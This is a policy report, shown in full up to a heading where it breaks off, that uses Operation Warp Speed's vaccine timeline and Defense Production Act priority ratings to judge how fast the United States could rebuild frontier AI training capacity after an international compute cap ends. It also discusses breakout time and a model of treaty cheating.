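# Operation Warp Speed as a benchmark for rapid American industrial mobilization, and what it implies for rebuilding AI training capacity

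## The 2020 vaccine program and the question asked of it

Operation Warp Speed was the 2020 United States program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Defense ran it jointly. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a fact sheet from June, gives the goal as 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 63.7 million doses released by the end of that month, about a fifth of the target, in *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021). But two vaccines had received emergency use authorization, the drug regulator's temporary permission to use an unlicensed product in a declared emergency, less than a year after scientists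 sequenced the virus. GAO called this considerably faster than any earlier vaccine in the country.

By December 2020, Matthew Hepburn, who led Operation Warp Speed's vaccine development, was calling the program "the new standard for rapid product development," according to the Military Health System's *Hepburn* (2020). The program could also serve as a benchmark for artificial intelligence. Governments may one day agree to cap the computing power used to train AI models, and the cap may later expire or collapse. The United States would then want to quickly regain its frontier training capacity, meaning the chips, data centers, power and staff needed to train a model at the leading edge. This report uses "reassembly" to mean bringing that capacity back into use after a cap has idled, dispersed or removed it, and asks whether the methods of 2020 would make reassembly faster.

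In May 2020 nobody knew whether any COVID-19 vaccine would work, whereas rebuilding AI training capacity restores a capability that engineers have already seen working. This difference affects every comparison between the two tasks.

The vaccine program's whole design followed from that uncertainty. Any candidate might fail on safety, efficacy, manufacturing or schedule, so officials spread their money across several. They looked at more than 100 candidates, chose 14, planned to narrow those to about seven, and ended with six companies using three technologies. Messenger RNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for the virus's spike protein into human cells. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless modified virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself, with an additive that strengthens the immune response. According to GAO, no licensed vaccine had used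 either of the first two technologies before. By January 2022, only three of the six companies' vaccines had reached the American public.

| Company | Technology | US status, January 11, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer (with BioNTech) | Messenger RNA | Licensed for ages 16 and over |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | Emergency authorization |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Emergency authorization |
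| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Not authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | Not authorized |
| Sanofi (with GSK) | Protein | Not authorized |

A country rebuilding AI capacity would have much less need to back six candidates at once, as the vaccine program did, and would have no counterpart to the large clinical trials. Its difficulties would look more like those GAO found in vaccine manufacturing: too few suitable plants, strained supply chains, awkward transfers of know-how between sites, and a shortage of trained people. So the industrial half of the program is the one worth studying for AI. Certainty about what works would fade during a long cap, since the old hardware may be obsolete and the people who ran it may have moved on.

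### Who ran it, what it cost and how it ended

HHS Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper oversaw the program. Their chief advisor was Moncef Slaoui, whom CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* describes as the former head of GlaxoSmithKline's vaccines division. Army General Gustave Perna was chief operating officer. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) lists five initiatives under them: vaccine development; therapeutics; supply, production and distribution; security; and research, acquisition and contracting. A memorandum of April 2021 gave Defense the lead on vaccine development, supply and security. HHS led therapeutics, and the two departments shared contracting.

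In practice, the health agencies handled the science, trials and regulation. The National Institutes of Health worked with the companies to align their large trials so the results would be comparable, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dealt with the states. The Defense Department signed contracts on HHS's behalf and protected the supply chain. Perna (2021) adds in Senate committee testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, that military logistics experts worked inside the vaccine plants. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at some of them.

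About two-thirds of the some 90 leaders on a July 2020 organization chart of Operation Warp Speed worked for the Defense Department, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Military personnel make up lion's share of Operation Warp Speed leaders*. Paul Mango, an HHS official, defended this by saying that nobody had ever asked the CDC to do logistics of this kind. Hepburn said that Defense "didn't take over a public health initiative" but collaborated on one. The chart probably overstates the military share of the work. GAO counted 76 Defense officials assigned to the partnership in September 2021, while HHS told the auditors that hundreds of its own people had contributed without a formal assignment.

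Any repeat of the program would depend on contracting. Acquisition officials told GAO that regular access to senior leaders had cut months from the normal process. They were also short of staff. One Defense office lent ten to twelve employees and asked them to work longer hours. It did not receive authority to add about 75 more until around May 2021, when most of the urgent buying was over.

Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the program by June 2020. Obligations, the sums the government has legally committed itself to pay, stood at about $13 billion at the end of 2020. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) puts them at no less than $20 billion by March 14, 2021. They had reached at least $29.8 billion by September 30, 2021. Perna's testimony of February 2021 gives more than $31 billion, but that figure is for contracts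 awarded, which may not match the sums obligated at that date.

The government stopped using the name Operation Warp Speed on January 20, 2021, when the administration changed, but the partnership continued. HHS and the Defense Department renamed it the Countermeasures Acceleration Group in April and dissolved it on December 31, 2021, leaving its duties to HHS. Defense agreed to keep helping with purchasing until at least September 2023. GAO was concerned about the handover because HHS had identified gaps in its workforce, including security staff, but had no strategy for filling them. *Maintaining Warp Speed*, a policy paper on medical preparedness, reports that vaccine developers preferred the program's central leadership to the fragmented structure that normally handles such work, and criticizes the program for being time-limited, reactive and specific to one disease. Anyone using the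 model for AI would have its documents and former staff to start from, but the organization no longer exists.

### Three mechanisms

Three of the program's industrial mechanisms could be reused. Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act of 1950 required suppliers to fill the program's rated orders before unrated ones. Advance purchase commitments were contracts, signed before a vaccine existed or was approved, to buy an agreed number of doses at an agreed price. At-risk manufacturing meant building plants and making vaccine while trials were still running, which HHS said increased "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

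These three do not deserve all the credit for the result. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, advise against giving the purchase commitments full credit, for reasons that also apply beyond them. Demand for a vaccine was enormous with or without a government order, and decades of public research had already produced key parts of the technology, such as the fatty particles that carry messenger RNA into cells. Hepburn said much the same of the military's own research, that without investments made ten years earlier there was "no way we could have achieved the speed". This is favorable for AI, since a country coming out of a cap would also have years of earlier work behind it.

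### Compute caps and breakout time

Training an AI model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a key determinant of what a model can do. The chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, counts chips, data centers and electricity together as "compute". Frontier training capacity is compute in that sense plus the people who know how to keep a very large training run going.

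A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power used to train a model. No such agreement between states is in force, but several have been drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model whose training took roughly four times the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them name thresholds, and their strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

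Caps also differ in what they count. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates limits on total operations from limits on the hardware that anyone may own and use. Scher and colleagues combine the two, forbidding more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. The number is so low because it limits how quickly unmonitored chips can accumulate operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so sixteen would need two years of flawless running to reach 10^24 operations, while a hundred thousand would pass 10^27 in just under four months.

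What happens after a cap depends heavily on what kind of cap it is. A limit on training alone could leave the chips in place, serving users of existing models, while a hardware limit might scatter or scrap them. AI would keep advancing in either case. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the limit. Scher and colleagues accept this point and would restrict some research as well.

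How a cap ends also matters. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. A cap could end through an agreed rise in the limit, a fixed expiry date, a formal withdrawal or an undetected violation. Finke notes that developers could use the final period before a fixed expiry date to prepare. The other side would not have that time if the cap ended through a violation.

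Breakout time is how long a state needs, after leaving or breaking a cap, to reach the capability the cap was meant to prevent. A government deciding whether to sign will ask how long its rival's breakout would take, and whether it could respond before the rival finished. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threshold for a pause should depend on how long a skilled team would need. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the worry about rivals in September 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

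Gan's model shows how reassembly enters this calculation. Two countries freeze their AI capability, and one of them may secretly resume. The other's response window is the time the cheat needs to catch up with the frozen frontier, minus the time the honest country needs to restart:

response window = rival's catch-up time − own restart time

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and the agreement fails once monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, that happens when the window drops below 6.89 months. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. Cooperation holds until month 18.9 if the leader can restart instantly,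 until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. By the same formula, the agreement could not hold even on its first day if the leader needed more than about five months to restart.

Gan presents these inputs as illustrative, and the resulting number of months should not be applied to a real treaty. The model also assumes that chips stay installed and increase in number during the pause. If a cap removed hardware, the cheat would have to rebuild too, and both terms in the subtraction would grow. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For a given rival, signing a cap is riskier for a country that would be slower to reassemble its own capacity. Finke similarly bases a recommended four months' notice for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far.

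But a country that can rebuild its AI training capacity quickly after another country cheats can also cheat quickly itself. Preparations that made a cap safer for the United States would give China less warning of American cheating, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice.

### What kind of benchmark

"Benchmark" can mean three things when people apply it to the vaccine program, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

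A benchmark can mean a record of elapsed time, used to estimate how quickly the United States might complete another project. That record depends heavily on the chosen start and end points. HHS had announced money for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on March 30, 2020 and for Moderna's on April 16, before the program existed. The goal also changed. Perna described it to the Senate as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough for 300 million people by mid-2021, which is much easier than 300 million doses by January.

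The benchmark can also mean a set of tools. The comparison then depends on which delay each tool removed and whether AI hardware faces the same delay, and hardly at all on the program's total time. A priority rating, for instance, moves an order up a queue, so it helps most where a queue is causing the delay.

A benchmark can also mean proof of political capacity. GAO's 2022 report leans toward this sense when it concludes that the government "has shown it can rapidly and effectively mobilize partnerships". That is a fair conclusion about 2020, when a pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans and Congress had approved the money. But it is weak evidence of what Congress would do if an AI treaty collapsed, with a rival abroad and perhaps a public that had liked the cap. The vaccine record cannot settle whether the political will would exist, so the rest of this report compares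 it with AI hardware in the other two senses, as a measure of time and as a stock of tools.

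## How long each step took

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, authorized the first vaccine against it 335 days later, and manufacturers took about ten more weeks to release the first 100 million doses in the United States. Operation Warp Speed began on May 15, more than a third of the way through those 335 days.

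The table counts days from both starting points. Most of the dates come from the Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Timeline* (2021) and from the contracts listed in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022). The government often announced a contract a day or more after signing it, so other accounts differ slightly. Phase 1 trials test a vaccine's safety in a small group. Phase 3 trials enroll thousands of people to test whether it prevents disease.

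| Date | Event | Days from genome | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 11, 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 | −125 |
| Jan 13 | Moderna completes its vaccine design | 2 | −123 |
| Feb 11 | First federal award (Johnson & Johnson, $21 million) | 31 | −94 |
| Mar 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 | −60 |
| Apr 16 | Moderna's development award ($430 million) | 96 | −29 |
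| May 15 | Operation Warp Speed launches | 125 | 0 |
| Jul 6 | First production contract (Novavax) | 177 | 52 |
| Jul 21 | Pfizer's purchase contract | 192 | 67 |
| Jul 27 | Moderna and Pfizer start phase 3 | 198 | 73 |
| Aug 5 | Johnson & Johnson's production contract | 207 | 82 |
| Aug 11 | Moderna's production contract | 213 | 88 |
| Aug 29 | AstraZeneca starts phase 3 | 231 | 106 |
| Sep 8 | Moderna's priority rating | 241 | 116 |
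| Sep 21 | Johnson & Johnson's priority rating | 254 | 129 |
| Sep 23 | Johnson & Johnson starts phase 3 | 256 | 131 |
| Dec 11 | FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 335 | 210 |
| Dec 18 | FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 | 217 |
| Dec 22 | Pfizer's priority rating | 346 | 221 |
| Feb 22, 2021 | Total releases have passed 100 million doses | 408 | 283 |
| Feb 27 | FDA authorizes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 413 | 288 |
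| Mar 29 | Moderna ships its 100 millionth dose | 443 | 318 |
| May 31 | Official target for enough doses for all adults | 506 | 381 |
| Jun 30 | Pfizer and Moderna have supplied over 360 million doses | 536 | 411 |
| Jul 31 | Pfizer and Moderna due to reach 600 million doses | 567 | 442 |

### Moderna's 342 days

Moderna had never brought a product to market and had no commercial manufacturing, so federal help should have mattered more to it than to a large drug company. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, says Moderna finalized its vaccine's design two days after the virus's genome was published. Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on February 7 and shipped it on February 24. The US government did not pay for that batch. Moderna says the funding came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for epidemic vaccines.

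The $430 million federal award came on April 16, a month after the first volunteer's injection. HHS announced it as up to $483 million. The $53 million difference matches a further award for manufacturing that Bown dates to May 24. On July 25 the government added $472 million for the phase 3 trial, which began two days later.

Officials signed Moderna's production contract, for 100 million doses, fifteen days after the phase 3 trial began. The priority rating came four weeks later, too late to affect the vaccine's design, the early trials or the start of phase 3. It could only help Moderna obtain materials for production.

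The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Moderna (2021) reported shipping more than 16 million doses to the government by the end of the year, less than two weeks later. This was possible only because its contractors had been making vaccine while the trial ran. Moderna shipped its 100 millionth dose on March 29, 230 days after the production contract, according to its chief executive, Bancel (2021), in *Moderna Ships 100 Millionth Dose of COVID-19 Vaccine to the U.S. Government*. That was two days before the company's target of the end of March, according to Pharmacy Times' *Moderna Provides Update on US COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*.

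### The critical path

Until December 2020, the trials were on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's shortest possible length. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days to reach authorization: 2 for design, 63 to make a first batch and start phase 1, 133 from the first volunteer to the start of phase 3, and 144 from then until authorization. Human testing and regulatory review thus took 277 days, about four-fifths of the total.

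Much of this waiting was biological. Slides from Moderna (2020) list the data it needed before starting phase 3, including antibody and safety results from phase 1 volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from phase 2, and animal studies showing protection against the virus and no sign that vaccination made the disease worse. Moderna did not have to finish phase 2 first, but the doses were 28 days apart, so any result that depended on the second dose took at least a month.

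Phase 3 also had a minimum length that more money could not have shortened. Moderna's trial enrolled 30,420 people at 99 centers, and the results covered a median of two months' follow-up, according to the review *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. Someone who joined on the first day, July 27, would have received a second dose on August 24 and completed two months of observation on October 24, 89 days after joining. The other 55 days, which more money might have shortened, were spent recruiting enough people, analyzing the results and reviewing the application.

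A safety scare could stop a trial. AstraZeneca paused its trials on September 8 after an unexpected illness in one British participant. The American trial resumed 45 days later, on October 23, after the FDA and an independent board had examined safety data from around the world, and no purchase order or priority rating could have ended the pause sooner.

These waits were fixed, but companies and officials ran other steps in parallel. Perna told the Senate that companies prepared their phase 3 sites while they were still applying to begin phase 1. GAO found that some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials or relied on data from other vaccines that used the same technology. All of the companies still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before moving to large trials.

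Officials also paid for supplies and plant capacity while the vaccines were still in trials:

- May 12: prefilled syringes
- June 1: capacity at a plant that makes drug substance, the vaccine's active material in bulk
- June 9 to 11: glass vials
- August 4: capacity for fill-finish, the stage that puts vaccine into vials
- October 13: more production of cell-culture materials, mixing bags and bioreactors

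The October agreement looks late because it came only eight weeks before the first authorization. One vaccine plant told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had taken a week before the pandemic. A 12-week wait would have used 84 of the 129 days between Moderna's production contract and its authorization.

Distribution planning overlapped with the trials too. All 64 state and local jurisdictions had submitted initial plans by October 19. Perna testified that deliveries of both vaccines began within 24 hours of authorization. The first Americans outside the trials received a dose on December 14.

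*Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, a Department of Defense chart from the summer of 2020, compares a typical vaccine timeline of 73 months with a planned 14. The typical timeline includes 42 months of trials and then 15 of manufacturing. The program planned to manufacture during the trials and to cut the regulator's usual 12-month review to three months. Officials chose the 73-month baseline themselves, so the saving of 59 months is best treated as a generous estimate. The change in the order of the steps, which let manufacturing start without waiting for the trials to end, is more useful than the total.

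### The production ramp and its targets

After the December authorizations, manufacturing became the step that set the schedule. GAO tracked the doses that had passed quality checks and were ready for distribution. Companies released an average of 8.3 million doses a week from mid-December to mid-February, and 23.8 million a week from late February to late March.

For eight weeks the figure stayed between about 6 million and 13 million, then jumped from 8.1 million to 24.2 million in a single week. Fill-finish and release probably explain some of the delay. In February Moderna had supplied 45.4 million doses and had another 33.2 million in vials, according to FDAnews' *Moderna to Deliver Second Round of 100 Million Vaccine Doses*. More than two-fifths of the doses it had put into vials had therefore not yet reached the government. Pharmacy Times reported short delays in final production and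 release at Catalent, which filled the vials for Moderna. Moderna's shipments rose from 18 million doses in January to 26 million in February and at least 44 million in March.

How far the program fell short depends on the target and the count used. BioCentury's *Slaoui confident ‘few hundred million’ COVID-19 vaccine doses will be available* (2020) reported that at the launch Slaoui expected "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. Morocco World News gave the schedule as 100 million doses by November, 200 million by December and 300 million by January. The Defense Department's chart set a deadline of January 1, 2021 for all 300 million, although 14 months counted from the genome would have ended in March.

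Officials soon lowered their public expectations. On August 13, Paul Mango of HHS described the goal as tens of millions of doses by January, according to Drug Topics' *Operation Warp Speed on track for COVID-19 vaccine distribution by January 2021*. Daily Times' *U.S. vaccinations in 2020 fall far short of target* reported that in early December officials still expected 40 million doses that month, enough for 20 million people. By December 21, HHS had reworded its fact sheet to keep the goal of 300 million doses but require only the "initial doses" to be available by January.

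Companies had released roughly 20 million doses by the end of 2020. About 12.4 million had shipped by December 30, according to a GAO finding reported in Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). Just over 3 million people had received a first dose, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). That count was incomplete because reports arrived late, and the daily figures GAO later published add up to about 5.5 million doses given by December 31. The program roughly met its August goal if one counts doses released, but it missed December's goal of 40 million by every measure.

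The program reached its original target of 300 million doses between mid-April and June, about two and a half to five months late. Releases had reached 226 million doses by March 29 and were growing by 28 million a week, a rate that would have passed 300 million in mid-April. Bown more cautiously estimates that deliveries exceeded 250 million doses by the end of April, and that Pfizer and Moderna alone had delivered over 360 million by the end of June.

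The later shortfall came mainly from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. *U.S. plan to vaccinate most Americans by summer* (Griffin, 2020) reported that the December plan depended on 150 million to 200 million shots from those two companies in the first quarter, in addition to the doses from Pfizer and Moderna. AstraZeneca never received American authorization, and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine averaged about 1.2 million doses a week in its first month of distribution. Pfizer and Moderna came close to or exceeded the 200 million doses their contracts called for by the end of March. Even the December plan would not have delivered 300 million doses in January, because regulators could not rule on the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines until 2021.

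The target of enough vaccine for all adults, about 265 million people, was probably also met late. GAO expected 400 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of May, enough for 200 million people, plus 87 million single-dose vaccines from Johnson & Johnson. Bown's figure of just over 360 million doses by the end of June covers only about 180 million people, and contamination at a plant had delayed Johnson & Johnson's supply. Pfizer and Moderna were due to reach 600 million doses by the end of July, enough for every adult without any other company's vaccine.

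### How much of the speed came from earlier work

Nagar and colleagues cautioned against crediting the purchase commitments with what decades of public research had made possible. The dates can be used to divide the credit roughly between the two.

Earlier research saved the most time before the first injection. The Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in October 2013 to develop its messenger RNA technology, according to GAO. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline* shows that by 2019 Moderna had published phase 1 results for vaccines against two potentially pandemic influenza strains and had early results for another virus. Government scientists who already knew what to target helped Moderna choose a stabilized form of the spike protein. Perna told the Senate that the new virus's similarity to the one that caused the earlier SARS disease had shaped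 the program's goals.

Before the genome appeared, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had agreed to a dry run to see how quickly they could respond to a new virus. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes the plan and gives Moderna's previous record as ten months, for a Zika vaccine. In 2020 the company went from genome to first injection in 65 days. The Zika figure may cover different steps, but early research typically takes eight months according to the Defense Department's chart, which also suggests a saving of at least half a year. Operation Warp Speed did not produce that saving, because it did not yet exist.

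Sanofi's candidate was the slowest of the six, even though it used the same protein technology as one of the company's influenza vaccines. Disappointing results from its first trial delayed large-scale manufacturing, and a new phase 2 study did not begin until February 22, 2021, when two other companies were already shipping tens of millions of doses.

It is harder to tell what shortened the gap between early and late trials. Perna testified that vaccine developers took 12 months to go from phase 1 to phase 3 during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, although they had laboratory data before the outbreak. Moderna took 133 days. Federal money paid for early preparation, but the trial also needed clinical centers. Its 99 centers began enrolling 102 days after the April award. That was too little time to build and staff so many, so most must already have been operating, but how many days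 this saved is unknown.

High infection rates then shortened phase 3. A vaccine trial needs enough people in the placebo group, who receive a dummy injection, to fall ill:

time needed ≈ cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × weekly infection rate)

Moderna's trial recorded 185 cases among roughly 15,200 people on placebo, about 1.2 percent, and 11 cases in the vaccine group. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, the trial would have needed about twice as long or twice as many volunteers to collect the same number of cases. The slower spread might have added two months, though the delay could have been shorter because such an effective vaccine would have shown a clear benefit with fewer cases. The program deliberately took advantage of the epidemic by enrolling at least 30,000 people per trial and using daily forecasts to choose trial sites where infections were likely to rise.

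Contracts from before 2020 also saved time, though mostly on paperwork. Johnson & Johnson's first award, made 94 days before the program's launch, modified a 2017 agreement. McKesson distributed vaccines under an option in a 2016 contract. HHS could reserve capacity at Emergent BioSolutions 17 days after the launch because the government had set up a standby arrangement with the company in 2012. Contamination at that plant later ruined doses, so signing the contract quickly did not ensure that vaccines arrived quickly.

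Comparing the United States with Europe helps isolate what the program added. Companies on both continents could draw on the same research, and their plants made some of the same vaccines. Yet the United States was the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available, in February 2021. Bown attributes this at least partly to manufacturing before approval. The lead lasted only until May, when European plants overtook cumulative American production. They made over 2.5 billion doses by the end of the year, against 1 billion in the United States. The program's clearest achievement was therefore a large supply of doses soon after authorization. Earlier science did more than the program to speed the development of Moderna's vaccine before testing, and the epidemic itself partly explains why the test was fast.

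### When the clock starts

The same project can seem to have taken years or months, depending on the start date one chooses, as Moderna's record shows.

| Start of the clock | To authorization | To Moderna's 100 millionth dose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal messenger RNA grant, October 2013 | about 7 years | about 7½ years |
| Genome, January 11, 2020 | 342 days | 443 days |
| Development award, April 16 | 246 days | 347 days |
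| Program launch, May 15 | 217 days | 318 days |
| Production contract, August 11 | 129 days | 230 days |
| Priority rating, September 8 | 101 days | 202 days |

Time to authorization is a poor guide to how long it would take to rebuild AI training capacity, because most of that time went to clinical trials. If a country still has working chip designs, suppliers and experienced staff when a compute cap ends, measuring from the production contract gives a closer comparison. If the cap has lasted long enough for the country to lose them, it would also have to do the equivalent of some of Moderna's work before August 2020, so the measurement should start earlier.

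The 230 days leave out Moderna's earlier preparation. The company had received money to expand manufacturing in May, almost three months before the production contract. It also relied on other companies' plants. Lonza made the drug substance in New Hampshire, and Catalent filled vials in Indiana. The interval therefore measures how quickly a company with a finished design and access to plants could reach volume production. It does not include the time needed to build a new plant or connect it to a power supply.

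## Priority ratings: how government orders were put first

The priority rating that Moderna received in September 2020 gave the government's order a legal claim to be filled before other customers' orders, both by Moderna's contractors and by their suppliers. The rating did not include any funding.

That claim rests on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense and to perform them before any others. Employment contracts are exempt, so a rating can secure materials and machine time but cannot assign workers to a company. Other parts of the Act let the government pay for new production capacity and give companies some protection from antitrust law when they plan together for emergencies. GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense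 Production Act* (2021) explains that Congress later widened "national defense" to include emergency preparedness, which allowed a law written for weapons to cover vaccines.

Ratings are routine in military buying. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) counts more than 2.5 million ratings from fiscal years 2018 to 2024 at the agencies it examined. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, placed fewer than 400 in 2019. Bown writes that most vaccine companies, their suppliers and even HHS officials knew little about the system before the pandemic. HHS opened an office for the Act only in June 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had four full-time employees working on the Act and borrowed 26 more, many of whom needed training.

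### Issuing and accepting a rated order

A 2012 executive order divides the power to rate orders among six departments: HHS for health resources, Agriculture for food, Energy for energy, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else, including construction materials. Before anyone can use a rating, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must find in writing that the program it supports is necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

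HHS's current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024). They are nearly identical on the relevant points to the version in force in 2020, which was published in the Federal Register (2015). By 2020 the health secretary had delegated the power to rate orders to an assistant secretary. Since 2022, according to HHS, that official has been able to approve only the lower of the two grades.

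A rated order must carry a rating code, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as dates. The date matters because a supplier has to rearrange its schedule only if it would otherwise deliver late.

The lower grade is DO and the higher is DX. Every vaccine contract whose grade is public was rated DO. A DX rating needs Cabinet-level approval, and in 2018 only 13 Defense Department programs had one, including the Minuteman III missile and Air Force One. A directive, which is an official instruction to do something or stop doing it, takes precedence over both grades.

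| Type of order | Goes ahead of | Normal time to accept or reject | Does the priority pass to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | Nothing | None set | No |
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days | Yes |
| DX | DO and unrated orders | 10 working days | Yes |
| Directive | DX, DO and unrated orders | No right to reject | Only if the directive authorizes it |

In an emergency, the buyer can require a supplier to accept or reject a rated order sooner. HHS's 2015 rule set the response time at two days. Commerce's rule, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), allowed the buyer to give the supplier as little as six hours if the disaster had already happened.

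Suppliers must accept a rated order unless one of the listed exceptions applies. A company that cannot deliver by the requested date must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot refuse because it has promised the capacity to an unrated customer. If necessary, it must divert goods already in production or ready to ship to the rated order.

A company must also refuse a DO order that would delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted. When two accepted orders of the same grade conflict, the company first fills the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates match, the one it received first. A DO rating therefore gives a buyer no advantage over other DO buyers, which became important once all six vaccine companies had DO ratings.

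In some cases, a supplier may choose whether to refuse an order. It may turn down a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale or payment, an order for something it does not supply, or a buyer other than the government who makes the same item. It may also refuse if filling the order would break another rule or order under the Act.

### The two-year limit

Another ground for refusing rated orders, based on a company's past supply, has caused confusion. Bown writes that companies must accept such orders only up to the quantity they supplied in the previous two years. He therefore concludes that the Act could have done little to force Pfizer and Moderna to expand in 2021. Even by the end of that year, Pfizer's American plants had supplied only about 600 million doses and Moderna's only about 300 million.

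The regulations do contain a two-year limit, but it appears in a clause about goods that a company makes, buys or provides "only for the supplier's own use". A company that has filled no orders for such goods in the past two years may refuse a rated order for them. Under the next sentence, a company that has sold "some of these items" must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. Bown quotes the second sentence without the first.

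"These items" most naturally means goods the company makes for its own use, so the two-year ceiling would not apply to a manufacturer whose business is selling vaccines, filters or bioreactor bags. Under the broad reading, Moderna could, oddly, have refused any rated order for its vaccine because it had sold no products before December 2020.

The wording is the same in HHS's 2015 and current rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has a matching clause for energy. Commerce's version is the same except that it leaves out services. In the section on accepting orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), Commerce's most recent revision of its system, changed only punctuation and number style.

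Bown's practical conclusion mostly holds, though for a different reason. A company that lacks the capacity to fill a rated order on time can offer a later date, and the sections on acceptance don't require it to build a new plant. The government could have claimed more of Pfizer's existing output than Bown allows, but it would still have had to pay to expand production.

### Passing the rating to suppliers

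A company holding a rated order must place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill it, and its suppliers must do the same, all the way down the chain. This duty is called flow-down. In the Code of Federal Regulations' example, a manufacturer with a DO order for a navigation system must use the same DO rating to buy the semiconductors that go into it.

Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led manufacturing for Operation Warp Speed, trained companies to do this. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, an article from the Defense Department's media service, DVIDS, describes his staff tracing a vaccine's supply chain down to the maker of a custom screw for one machine. A company may leave the rating off small purchases if it can get timely delivery without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the limit for such purchases at $125,000 in 2024.

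The rating covers packaging, services, supplies for maintenance and repair, and materials that go into the product. A company may not use it to get more than it needs or to get supplies sooner than it needs them. If the company combines American and foreign business in one purchase, it must mark the rated quantity separately, and the supplier gives preference only to that quantity. Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, said officials had to ensure that companies used the Act only for US government orders, although several were also selling vaccine around the world.

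An ordinary priority rating does not cover production equipment. A vaccine manufacturer could use its rating to buy filters or cell-culture materials, but it needed separate permission to rate an order for the machines that used them. It also needed permission to rate orders for plant expansion materials, unless those materials became part of a construction project that already had a rating. Under HHS's rules, companies send requests for equipment ratings to Commerce. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for priority rating authority* also lists production and construction equipment among the items that need a special request.

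Pfizer's experience suggests that this distinction mattered. Its December 2020 rating covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. In February 2021 the new administration extended the rating to filling pumps and filtration units, which officials called critical to making the vaccine. For the six weeks before that, Pfizer's rating apparently had not covered them.

HHS may also let a company use a rating before it has a government contract, which is the closest the priority system comes to at-risk manufacturing. Officials consider how likely the contract is, whether the company is the only source, and whether the item has a long lead time. If the contract never comes, the company must cancel the ratings, and the government pays none of the cancellation costs.

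### Disputes, protection and penalties

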